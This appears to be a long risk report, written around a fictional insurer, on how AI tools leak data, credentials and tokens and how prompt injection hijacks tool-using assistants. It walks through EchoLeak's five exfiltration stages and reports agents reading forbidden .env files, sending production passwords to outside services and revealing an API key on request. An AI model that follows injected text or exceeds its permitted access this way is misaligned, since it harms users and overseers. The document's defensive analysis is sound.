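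The Claude pages included company documents and employee performance reviews, according to media reports cited in Kumari's *Why publicly shared AI chats can become privacy nightmare for enterprises*. More than 200 conversations reportedly appeared in the results, some only weeks old, and the number of affected users is unknown. A shared link may reveal every earlier message in the conversation, according to *Think before you link* (2026) by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A handler who shares a chat to show a colleague one paragraph can therefore also expose a medical report she pasted earlier.

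The technical cause was probably a conflict between two instructions to search engines. A website's owner can use a robots.txt file to ask search engines not to visit certain pages, and can add a "noindex" instruction to a page to ask them not to list it. A search engine that obeys robots.txt doesn't open the blocked page, so it doesn't read the noindex instruction and may still list the page's address if it finds it on another site. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found both instructions on Claude's shared pages on 27 July. It did not establish whether the noindex instruction was there before the weekend, and other outlets had reported that it was missing.

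Anthropic replied that nobody can guess the links and that they can be discovered only if users share them. That may explain how search engines found the addresses, but users could reasonably have thought that "Anyone with a link" meant the people they had sent it to. An employer loses control once the employee creates the link. If she used a personal account, Calder can't see or revoke the link.

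AI agents have since published confidential material without anyone using a share button. Developers often attach screenshots to a proposed code change so that colleagues can check how it looks. GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code, lets people attach images to changes in a private project through its website, but not through the typed commands that agents use. Some agents instead put the images in a public project and linked to them. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports that the security firm Glow found more than 13,000 such images, including client information and financial data. In 93% of cases, the images were under a developer's own username, where the employer would be less likely to look. Glow sells endpoint security, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but the explanation is specific enough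 for Calder to check its own coding agent this week.

### Old permissions and new copies

Data can also reach the wrong person without leaving the company, as when the hiring manager asked for pay benchmarks and received executives' salaries. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows an employee only what she already has permission to view, but that permission may be too broad. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) notes that Microsoft calls overly broad permissions one of the most common risks when firms introduce Copilot. A manager at Calder who moved from personnel to claims two years ago, well before the company bought its assistant, may still have access to the redundancy plans because nobody removed it. The assistant might then quote those plans when she asks for help with next year's staffing.

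Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells software for monitoring agents, told John that his firm has seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it. He did not say how many. Palmer (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* that two-thirds of organisations in a survey of security leaders had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing data. The survey came from CoreView, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365.

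Companies can label an email "confidential" and set a rule that stops Copilot from processing it. In a confirmed case from early 2026, a coding error caused Copilot Chat to ignore this rule for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported the fault on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was spreading by 10 February. The fault therefore lasted at least 20 days for some customers. Copilot summarised emails from users' own folders, and the fault isn't known to have exposed them to strangers, but it did let Copilot process emails that companies had chosen to withhold from it.

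Retrieval can remove access rules altogether. To make documents searchable, software usually copies them, cuts them into passages and stores the passages in an index. The filing system holds the list of people who may open the original. Unless a developer arranges for the index to include that list, every user can retrieve every passage. Even a copied list can go out of date. If Calder removes someone's access to a file on Monday and the index updates on Sunday, the assistant can quote the file to him for six more days. The problem is even simpler with Calder's claims assistant, which searches with one account that can open all 400,000 customer records.

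An attack on McKinsey's internal assistant, Lilli, gives an idea of how much such a store can hold. In late February 2026, CodeWall, a security start-up, used an AI agent to attack the system. The Stack reports that the agent found 22 entry points that required no login, and that a flaw in one of them let the agent send commands to the database. CodeWall said its agent reached 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 3.68 million passages prepared for retrieval, according to DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026).

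McKinsey (2026) confirmed the weakness and fixed it within hours. It said an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data. The AI Incident Database therefore lists the break-in as reported and the exposure of messages and files as alleged. The totals for messages and files count what the agent could allegedly reach, which may be far more than it read.

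### Logs and failures at the provider

Chat logs make ordinary security mistakes more damaging because they store everyone's prompts in one place. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* makes this point about a misconfigured system whose operator had recorded every interaction for training or quality purposes.

A firm's prompts may also end up in the logs of a company it barely knows. 302.ai sells access to many chatbots through one subscription, so customers' prompts pass through its systems before reaching the model makers. *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that Cybernews researchers found 17.6 million of 302.ai's files in online storage that anyone could open. They included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with names and home addresses and some from companies' customer support. According to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million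 files*, the researchers found the files in early August 2026, and the storage closed about a month later. Nobody outside 302.ai knows how long it had been open before the researchers found it. Cybernews has no evidence that criminals copied the data but can't rule it out.

Faults in a large provider's software can also leak data. Moia and colleagues mention one in an open-source component of ChatGPT that leaked active users' names, email addresses and payment details. A customer can't prevent such faults and can only limit what data the provider holds.

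### What the figures count

Surveys find that shadow AI is common, but their estimates vary widely. Microsoft found that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, according to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees, in which 59% used unapproved tools, including 93% of executives and senior managers. Butler (2026), writing for Thomson Reuters, gives 27% for government professionals. The surveys covered different groups and probably used different definitions of "unapproved", and none of the percentages shows what staff typed into the tools. Microsoft and Thomson Reuters also sell AI tools that an employer could approve instead.

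Harmonic Security, which sells software for controlling what staff share with AI tools, analysed the text of over 176,000 prompts from about 8,000 users in the first quarter of 2025 and classed 6.7% as sensitive, according to Zawya's *How unsanctioned staff AI use exposes firms to data breach?*. That is roughly 11,800 prompts, or about 1.5 per user. If Calder's 1,200 staff behaved the same way, they would send nearly 1,800 sensitive prompts a quarter. This is a count of risky prompts, not losses, because every one of them could go to a contracted provider, or to an uncontracted one without causing further harm. The sample is also nearly two years old and comes from firms that let Harmonic monitor their prompts.

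The figures in Help Net Security's *AI chatbots are sliding toward a privacy crisis* (2025) also call for caution. Harmonic found sensitive data in about 20% of the files that companies uploaded to AI tools. Concentric AI, another security vendor, counted around three million sensitive records per organisation that tools such as Copilot "exposed" in half a year. The second figure is unlikely to mean that every record reached someone who misused it, because the firms concerned would probably have gone out of business.

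IBM's annual Cost of a Data Breach report comes closer to measuring losses. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 and puts the average cost at $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). The Ponemon Institute carried out the study, and IBM, which sells data security products, sponsored and analysed it. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* reports that incidents involving shadow AI rose to 43% from 20% a year earlier, and their average cost to $5.39 million from $4.63 million. Nearly half involved the loss or compromise of data, and more than one in five organisations reported paying a fine.

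Every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach, so the 43% does not measure how likely a company is to have one, even if it tolerates shadow AI. It also may not be directly comparable with the earlier 20%. Cybersecurity Dive describes the new figure as a share of security incidents, while ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more* described the 2025 figure as the share of organisations with a breach due to shadow AI.

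The cost is about 8% above the average for all breaches, a modest difference that could also reflect the kinds of firms that have the most shadow AI. Alston & Bird report that 68% of the breached organisations had no policies for overseeing AI or managing shadow AI, but without a comparison group of firms that had no breach, this figure can't show how much a policy helps. Calder should also be careful with the dollar figures, which are averages across 17 industries. IBM puts the average breach cost for financial services at about $6.3 million.

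### Do bans push use out of sight?

The argument against a ban is that staff will keep using AI where their employer can't see it. If Calder blocks every public chatbot on its office computers, a handler with a deadline can photograph the medical report and upload it from her phone. Calder then has no contract with the provider, no log of the prompt and no filter on what she uploads. The handler is also unlikely to mention it if she expects punishment. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes this view and advises reducing shadow AI instead of trying to eliminate it, since no organisation can block every tool. In older guidance on unapproved technology, the NCSC warns that when an employer blames or punishes staff, their colleagues stop reporting what they use.

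Confidential data can leak when an outage leads employees to switch AI tools. ITPro's *Looking for workarounds* describes a CultureAI analysis of the 2026 Microsoft 365 outage, which found that one in eleven Copilot users switched to another AI tool. Of those who switched, 40% used free accounts or tools that needed no account, and a third of that group entered personal or sensitive business data. Multiplying these shares suggests that about 12 in every 1,000 Copilot users entered such data into these tools. Harmonic separately found a 120% increase in Copilot users visiting free AI tools.

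This only partly supports the argument. Most users waited for the outage to end, and an outage of a few hours is different from a permanent ban. A ban gives people more time to find a workaround, but it also makes using one a clear violation. Both companies sell software for overseeing AI use, so both benefit from the conclusion that blocking fails. A better test would compare similar firms before and after a ban and measure what staff did on their own phones, which is what employers find hardest to observe.

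Approving a tool does not solve the problem on its own either. *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* (Milburn, 2026) reports that about 34% of the 2,000 people in a BlackFog survey used free versions of tools their company had approved. BlackFog is another security vendor, but the finding is plausible because a free version is often a different login to the same website. To keep staff from using the free version, an approved tool probably has to be as good and as easy to reach as the one they use at home. Calder would do well to block services with unacceptable terms, provide a decent alternative, and name a second approved tool for when the first one fails.

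### What the other controls can do

Data-loss prevention software inspects what staff send and blocks text that matches a rule, so it can be more selective than a ban. Michael Marriott of Harmonic told ITPro that an employee should be able to analyse a public article in a free chatbot, while the software stops her from pasting a customer contract and explains why. The software recognises account numbers far more reliably than a sentence about someone's back injury, and it doesn't cover personal phones. It can also fail unnoticed, as Microsoft's did. Office365ITPros tested the Copilot rule by sending a labelled email about an invented project and asking the assistant about it. Calder should run this easy test in several folders after each update.

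Cleaning up permissions deals with the redundancy plans but doesn't prevent pasting. It is slow because someone has to decide who needs each folder. In the meantime, Microsoft customers can use a setting called Restricted Content Discovery to hide whole sites from Copilot. Bargury doubts that these measures are enough. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, he compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to Whac-a-Mole and recommends detecting misuse and reacting quickly. His company sells that detection, and someone may already have read the file by the time an alert arrives. Still, he is right that a clean-up goes out of date as soon as people change jobs, so Calder needs both the clean-up and detection. The most valuable change to its claims assistant is to make each search use the permissions of the handler who asked.

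Retention terms limit how much data a fault at the provider can expose. If a provider deletes prompts after 30 days, someone who breaks in gets one month of Calder's claims instead of three years. The contract should also forbid training on Calder's data and bind every company that handles a prompt, including middlemen such as 302.ai. These terms don't help with personal accounts, because Calder is not a party to the agreements that cover them.

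Redaction removes identifying details before the text goes to the model. It protects against the widest range of failures, because a provider can't leak details it never received. But summaries become less useful as more detail is removed, and what remains may still identify someone. One expert quoted by Подмосковье сегодня notes that a prompt without names can still point to a particular organisation. Similarly, a report about a lighthouse keeper with a spinal injury could identify the person without naming them.

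### Calder's data exposure scenario

Calder's scenario about the wrong Margaret Hughes doesn't cover public chatbots, which need a scenario of their own. Suppose Calder blocks these chatbots on office computers and has no approved fallback for its claims assistant. If a handler pastes a medical report into a personal account, Calder already has a data exposure, but the loss may be small if Calder learns of the mistake and the handler deletes the conversation. For a much larger loss, an outsider would have to see the report, and the shared conversations of 2025 and 2026 show a realistic way this could happen. IT owns the block, but the head of claims owns the scenario because she sets the handlers' deadlines and decides what they should do when the assistant is down.

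When the claims assistant is down, a handler might paste a claimant's medical report into a personal chatbot account. If the handler then shares the conversation by link, the chatbot could put it on a public web page, where strangers could read the claimant's medical details if someone posts the link where a search engine finds it. Calder would face an investigation and have to pay compensation and possibly a fine. Calder's block on public chatbots would not prevent this, because it does not cover personal phones. The head of claims is accountable.

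## How do AI tools expose passwords, keys and access tokens?

AI tools expose credentials when people paste them into prompts, when coding agents read them or copy them into other files, and when thieves break into an outside AI service that holds them. Unlike other leaked data, a leaked credential can cause a loss that keeps growing. Someone who obtains the key to Calder Mutual's claims database can read every medical report in it, not just one, including those that arrive next week, until Calder revokes the key (stops it from working). Calder can't take back a leaked report, but it can revoke a key within minutes of learning that it was stolen.

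### Types of credential

People prove their identity with a password, and many systems also require a second proof, such as a code from their phone. An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to another program's API (application programming interface), which is the set of requests that program accepts. A program has no phone to receive a code, so anyone who has the key can usually use it, and many keys work until someone revokes them.

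An access token is a string that a service issues after a successful sign-in. It often expires within hours, but it may come with a refresh token, which can fetch new access tokens for much longer. Tokens also let a user authorize one service to act in her account at another without handing over her password. This is called delegated access, and the usual standard for it is OAuth. If a Calder handler clicks "Allow" so that an AI note-taker can read her calendar, the note-taker's supplier stores a token for her account. A thief who copies that token may be able to get the same access without her password or her phone.

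### How credentials get out

The simplest way to expose a password is to include it in a prompt. A developer whose program can't reach the claims database may paste the whole error message into a chatbot, and the message may contain the password. The model can then write the password into the code it produces, because that makes the program work. If the developer saves the code to a shared project, everyone with access to the project can see the password.

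Coding agents can also find credentials that nobody pasted into a prompt. Developers often keep them in a configuration file, commonly named .env, or in environment variables, which are named values the operating system passes to programs. An agent on the developer's computer can usually read both. Whatever it reads goes into the model's input, which is sent to the model's provider.

Written instructions don't reliably stop an AI tool from reading files that contain credentials. The blog post *Claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (eve.gd, 2026) describes a colleague who had told Claude in a project's instruction file not to read the .env file. Claude read it anyway. This is one person's experience, but it fits what is known about system prompts, which also influence a model's behavior without guaranteeing it. An operating system rule that denies the agent access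 to the file would be a much stronger safeguard.

*'I leaked secrets'*, a November 2026 TechRadar article (Udinmwen, 2026), describes a coding assistant that read a whole configuration file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent production passwords (those for live systems) to an external AI service. When it couldn't find the file, it read all the computer's environment variables instead. The article attributes the repetition to agents' lack of lasting memory, so a warning in one session did not carry over to the next. A company in this position could replace its passwords after the first session, and the assistant could send the new ones to the same service a few days later.

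The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor, and relies partly on the assistant's own admission. That is weak evidence because a language model can describe its own actions incorrectly, and a log of the files it opened would be better. Still, the account is plausible because the assistant was doing a routine code review, and the incident could have happened without an attacker or an unusual fault.

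Credentials also leak through the settings that connect a model to its tools. Many developers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for making these connections, and each connection usually needs a credential. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different credentials in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 still worked when GitGuardian found them. Some popular setup guides tell users to put the key directly in the file, so many of the developers who exposed credentials were presumably following instructions.

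Agents create new copies of passwords, keys and access tokens as they work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs a command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, a security company, found 104,185 such files in public projects, containing 2,539 real credentials. Apiiro also found credentials in chat transcripts and in the notes that agents keep for later sessions. Claude Code tries to keep the settings file out of shared code, but the protection applies to only one computer and isn't copied with the project.

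The same file can also end up in published software. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), a scan of about 46,500 packages found the file in 428 of them, and 33 of those files, or one in 13, held working credentials. Apiiro's study found about one credential for every 41 files. The two studies looked in different places, so Calder can't safely apply either rate to its own projects.

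An agent may also give a credential to someone who asks. In March 2026 a researcher at METR, the AI evaluator, ran agents on a web server that was supposed to require a Google login. METR (2026) says a fault in the AI-written software turned the login off without warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that an attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal its API key.

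FINOS treats deliberate searches for credentials as a separate risk, *Agent-Mediated Credential Discovery and Harvesting*, number 29 in its catalogue. In this scenario, an attacker manipulates an agent, for example with injected instructions, into searching configuration files, logs, databases and cloud key stores. The agent can test each credential it finds and use the working ones to reach further systems. The entry is a useful list of places to check, but it doesn't estimate how likely the attack is. It also assumes manipulation, so a team that follows it literally could miss the NordLayer case, in which an agent found the passwords during ordinary work.

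### What happened at Salesloft and Vercel

Outside AI services often hold credentials for many customers. The coding tool OpenCode, for example, has a Console that stores users' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Attackers broke into the Console on 16 October 2026, and *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4% of users. Some of them reported unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000 (Global Security Mag, *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges*, 2026).

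The 2025 theft from Salesloft was much larger. Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' connections to other systems, including Salesforce, where many firms keep their sales records. Salesloft said an intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025, later entered Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens (The Record, *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub*). Google found that the thief used them to take Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August, and it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (The Hacker News, *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025).

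On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which cancelled the existing tokens. The alert did not mention that the tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers who took it for routine maintenance would have had no reason to check what data the attackers already had. This mattered because the attackers searched the stolen data for more credentials.

The chatbot was involved because it held the tokens, and none of these reports describes its model revealing anything. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. That is true in that the break-in began at GitHub, but Drift's environment stored the tokens in a form that a thief could use. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

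At Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, an AI product played a slightly larger part. Context.ai offered an "AI Office Suite" whose agents could act in a user's other accounts. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings apparently let those permissions apply to its company Google accounts. An intruder then stole OAuth tokens from Context.ai. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to malware at Context.ai around February 2026.

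According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and finally read customers' environment variables. Vercel encrypted all of these variables, but its systems could decrypt the ones customers had stored as "non-sensitive". Vercel told customers to replace any API keys and passwords among those, and warned that deleting a project would not be enough, because a stolen key to another system would still work.

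Again, neither company describes a model leaking the tokens. The AI product mattered because its agents needed access to other accounts, which gave the employee a reason to click "Allow All". The employee's use of the product was also, in effect, shadow AI, because Context.ai said Vercel was not a customer. Context.ai stopped the intrusion in March but learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens. Calder could not have revoked such a token in time if it had not known the token existed. But it can stop staff from granting outside applications access to company accounts without approval.

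### What the GitGuardian figures measure

GitGuardian scans public code for exposed credentials and sells software that finds them. In its 2026 report, it counted 28.65 million new exposed credentials on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Exposed credentials for AI services rose by 81% to about 1.28 million. The total rose because people wrote far more code: the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) grew by about 43%, while exposed credentials per commit fell by roughly 6%.

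In 2025, 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The report does not support the conclusion that using an AI assistant doubles the risk.

Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 leaked credentials per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 in December, about the same as the human rate. From April, its commits were also about twice as long as human ones on average, but this difference also disappeared by the end of the year. If an assistant's commits are twice as long as a human's and leak twice as often, its leak rate per line is about the same.

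GitGuardian recognises AI-assisted commits by a tag in their metadata. Developers can remove the tag, and many other tools may not add one, so the comparison group probably contains a good deal of AI-written code. People who build applications with Claude Code may also be less experienced than those in the comparison group, or may connect their applications to more services that need keys. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the year's average of 3.2% is higher than the peak month's 31 per 1,000 (3.1%). GitGuardian may have counted the two differently, but it does not say so.

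The figure for private code may be more relevant to Calder. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Developers are less careful when they think only colleagues will see the code, and a coding agent can read all of it. Of the incidents, 28% occurred entirely outside code, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira, where people often paste passwords while trying to fix something urgent. An assistant that searches those messages could return a password to an employee who asks how to get into the database.

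### How much damage one credential can do

The damage from an exposed credential depends on what it permits, how long it lasts and how quickly someone revokes it. It also depends on which systems accept the credential, which computers it can be used from, and whether those systems hold further credentials.

A thief can use a stolen credential until it expires or is revoked, whichever comes first. The number of records the thief can copy is that length of time multiplied by the copying speed, up to the total number of records the credential gives access to.

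Suppose a thief can copy 1,000 of Calder's records an hour, and Calder takes three weeks (504 hours) to notice. The first credential below is like the one the claims assistant uses now. Calder could instead issue a credential like the second for each claim.

| | Broad permanent key | Narrow one-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Reads all 400,000 customer records | Reads one customer record |
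| Lifetime | No expiry | One hour |
| Reach | Works from any computer | Works only from the assistant's server |
| Time the thief has | 504 hours | At most one hour |
| Records he could copy at his speed | 504,000 | 1,000 |
| Records exposed | 400,000 | 1 |

The copying speed is invented, but the result doesn't depend much on it. For Calder, limiting which records a credential opens matters more than limiting how long it lasts. A one-hour token that opens every record would expose 1,000 records, while a permanent key to a single record would expose one. The narrow token makes even that loss unlikely, because the thief would first have to break into the assistant's server.

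The attacker used METR's stolen key for three weeks and consumed AI credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR's researchers run so many tests that the attacker's usage looked like normal work, and METR had no way to cap spending on that key.

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an attacker who supplied a black-market service with stolen keys and made over 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours. The victim's bill was nearly $1 million, or roughly $125,000 an hour, about 100 times the rate at METR. A stolen token that expires after an hour could therefore still be very expensive if it has no spending cap. In several incidents that Google's security teams investigated, attackers used stolen keys to switch on AI services that the victim had switched off, so Calder should also check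 the permissions of keys it doesn't use for AI.

The hardest part to estimate is how far a credential leak will spread, because one credential can be used to steal others. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports a case involving LiteLLM, software that routes requests to AI models. Nobody had revoked a leaked master key, so attackers could use it to steal GitHub tokens and then release a malicious software package, which stole credentials from people who installed it.

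Revocation is often slow or never happens. When GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) found that the median working credential in public code had been there for 784 days. The scan left out credentials that had already been revoked, so this isn't the typical time to revocation, but Calder shouldn't assume that a leaked key will stop working by itself.

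### Which controls help

If each agent has its own identity, it signs in with its own account instead of a developer's. Calder can then limit what the agent may do, see its actions separately in the logs, and cut it off without locking the developer out. But the claims assistant's own account can already open every record, so a separate identity helps only if someone also narrows its permissions. Narrowing them follows least privilege, the rule that a person or system should have only the access its task needs.

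A secret store is software that keeps credentials in one protected place and gives them to approved programs. It can replace the copies that build up on developers' computers. GitGuardian analysed data that a malicious program had stolen from 6,943 machines and found each working credential in about eight places on the same machine. A secret store protects less against an agent that has permission to fetch credentials, since the agent can then print them in a log.

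Brokered access avoids this by never giving the agent the real credential. *AWS Security Digest 260* describes a proxy for Amazon's cloud that gives the agent fake keys, checks each request and re-signs it with the real ones. *TrapDoor*, a blog post by the security vendor Prismor, describes a simpler version in which the model writes a placeholder. Other software inserts the password just before the command runs, then removes it from the output. A filter that looks for the exact password may miss an altered copy, such as one the command has encoded, so the proxy seems the safer design.

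Neither design stops an agent from misusing the access it has. If Calder's agent is allowed to delete claims through the broker, it can do so without the password. The broker also becomes an attractive target. Help Net Security mentions an attacker who used a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials.

Scanning for credentials is inexpensive and catches many mistakes, but it also misses many. GitHub blocks public code that contains types of credentials it recognises, unless the developer overrides the block. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the leak rate for those types. However, 51.8% of the working credentials in Truffle Security's scan were of types that GitHub doesn't block by default, including database connection strings and Google's Gemini keys. Apiiro found that two common scanners also tend to miss passwords inside saved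 commands, because these can look like ordinary words. Calder should therefore scan the folders where agents keep settings and transcripts, and keep those folders out of shared code.

Rotation, the regular replacement of credentials, limits how long a thief can use a stolen key undetected. It is difficult because several programs may use the same key and stop working when it changes. Monthly rotation wouldn't have helped the company that lost nearly $1 million in eight hours. Tokens that expire within an hour give a thief less time, and spending caps limit the bill until they expire. For Calder, the best first step is probably to reduce the claims assistant's account permissions, since that limits the damage however the key is leaked. The next is to remove production keys from developers' computers.

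### Calder's credential scenario

Calder allows its coding agent on test systems only, which is supposed to keep it away from live data. But suppose a developer copies the production database key into a test configuration file to investigate a fault that appears only with real claims. The agent reads the file and proposes a command that contains the key. The developer tells it not to ask again, so it saves the command in its settings file. She later copies the project to her personal GitHub account to finish the work at home, and doesn't notice that the project is public.

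The head of software development owns this scenario because he decides which keys developers may keep on their computers.

> If a developer leaves the production database key in a test configuration file, the coding agent could save the key in its settings, which the developer could then publish with the project. If the key still works and the database accepts connections from outside Calder, a stranger could copy up to 400,000 customer records. Calder would then have to investigate, notify customers and pay compensation, and might also be fined. Restricting the agent to test systems would not prevent this, because the key is already on them. GitHub's default block does not cover database connection strings. The head of software development is accountable.

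## How can text from outside take over an AI system that uses tools?

Text from outside can take over an AI system because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no fixed boundary to show which parts have authority. If a claimant's attachment contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, Calder Mutual's claims assistant may follow it, using whatever access Calder has given the assistant.

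Before the model runs, software joins the system prompt, the handler's request and the attachment into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The markers that separate the parts are also tokens, so the priority the model gives the operator's text is only a learned tendency, and its strength varies with the wording. By contrast, an operating system enforces file permissions by checking who is requesting a file before opening it, and the file's contents cannot change the result.

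### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the attacker types into the system himself. For example, a visitor to a shop's website might get its chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions and offer him a discount. Simon Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection in September 2022, when most known examples were direct.

In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the system will read later, such as a web page, an email or a file, so he needs no access to the system itself. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating this in 2023, when hidden text on a web page caused a chatbot to override its rules. The distinction between direct and indirect injection is a little less clear when Calder's assistant answers an email by itself, because the claimant's message is both the request and the outside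 text.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to persuade a model to break its developer's rules, for instance by writing malware. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish this from prompt injection, though they note that an injection can aim to cause a jailbreak. Other writers use the terms more loosely, and Reddy and Gujral list a famous ChatGPT jailbreak among their examples of injection.

The difference matters to a firm choosing a model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is useful if Calder worries about staff misusing the model, but Calder can't learn from it how the model would handle a hostile attachment. Vetting staff doesn't help with attachments either, because the handler who triggers an indirect injection is only doing her job.

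### What the attacker needs

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions an attacker needs to steal data: the system has access to private data, it reads text that the attacker controls, and it can send data out. Calder's assistant meets all three, because it can open every customer record, reads email from strangers and can write to any address. Removing any one condition would stop the theft. For example, an assistant that can open only the sender's own claim cannot leak anyone else's medical report.

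The system's ability to send data out is the easiest condition to overlook. Email is an obvious route, but a system can also send data by requesting a web page whose address contains the data, or by displaying a picture stored on someone else's server.

To cause an unauthorised action, an attacker needs only a system that reads his text and has a tool that can do damage. An injected instruction could make Calder's coding agent delete a test database, even if the agent held no private data and could not send anything out. An injected instruction could also make the claims assistant email a fraudster a promise to pay his claim, and Calder would then have to dispute that promise.

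Some injections cause a loss without using a tool. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, describes a recruitment system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides text in his CV telling the system to approve it. A claimant could do the same with a repair invoice, so that the assistant describes a weak claim as fully documented in its summary. The handler would then approve the payment herself, so restricting the assistant's permissions would not prevent the loss.

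### The confused deputy

Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy, a programmer, described the original case in 1988. A compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Calder's assistant is in a similar position because it reads the claimant's email and can open other people's files, which the claimant can't.

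Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy by making it check whose authority it is using. In December 2025, David C argued that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that no such repair exists for the model itself. He was correcting a common comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a website form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never treats that text as a command. A language model processes all text the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers who expect an equivalent of the parameterised query may buy a filter and wrongly think they have solved the problem.

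David C advises firms to expect some risk of prompt injection to remain whatever safeguards they use, and to limit the damage with ordinary software that restricts what the system can do. If a firm can't tolerate the remaining risk, it should probably not use a language model for that job. He worries that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases but few had defences, and developers changed how they worked only after a decade of breaches.

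David C's argument is convincing for the model but weaker for the system around it, because software outside the model can enforce a boundary that the model lacks. He recommends designs that do this. He also says only that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated, which is a forecast rather than a proof.

### EchoLeak in stages

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't need to open it, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The attack, which they called EchoLeak, had five stages:

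1. The attacker sends the email. It reads like ordinary business advice to a person and never mentions Copilot, so Microsoft's injection filter lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a subject that the email covers, such as staff leave. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions in the email and writes sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software removes outside links from answers, but it overlooks a less common way of writing them.
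4. The address is that of a picture, so the employee's screen tries to load it automatically. The request for the picture carries the data, and nobody has to click.
5. A security setting blocks pictures from unapproved sites. The attacker gets around it with a Microsoft Teams service that is on the approved list and fetches pages from elsewhere.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone used it against a real victim. In the public vulnerability record held by GCVE (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed exploitation as "none" on 14 June, although it rated the technical impact as "total". A lack of reports from victims would be weak evidence on its own, because the email also told Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen at most a broken picture.

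Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind, meaning that it targeted a real product, not that it was used on a real victim. Willison had already seen similar flaws in about a dozen products, but those worked only if the user clicked a link.

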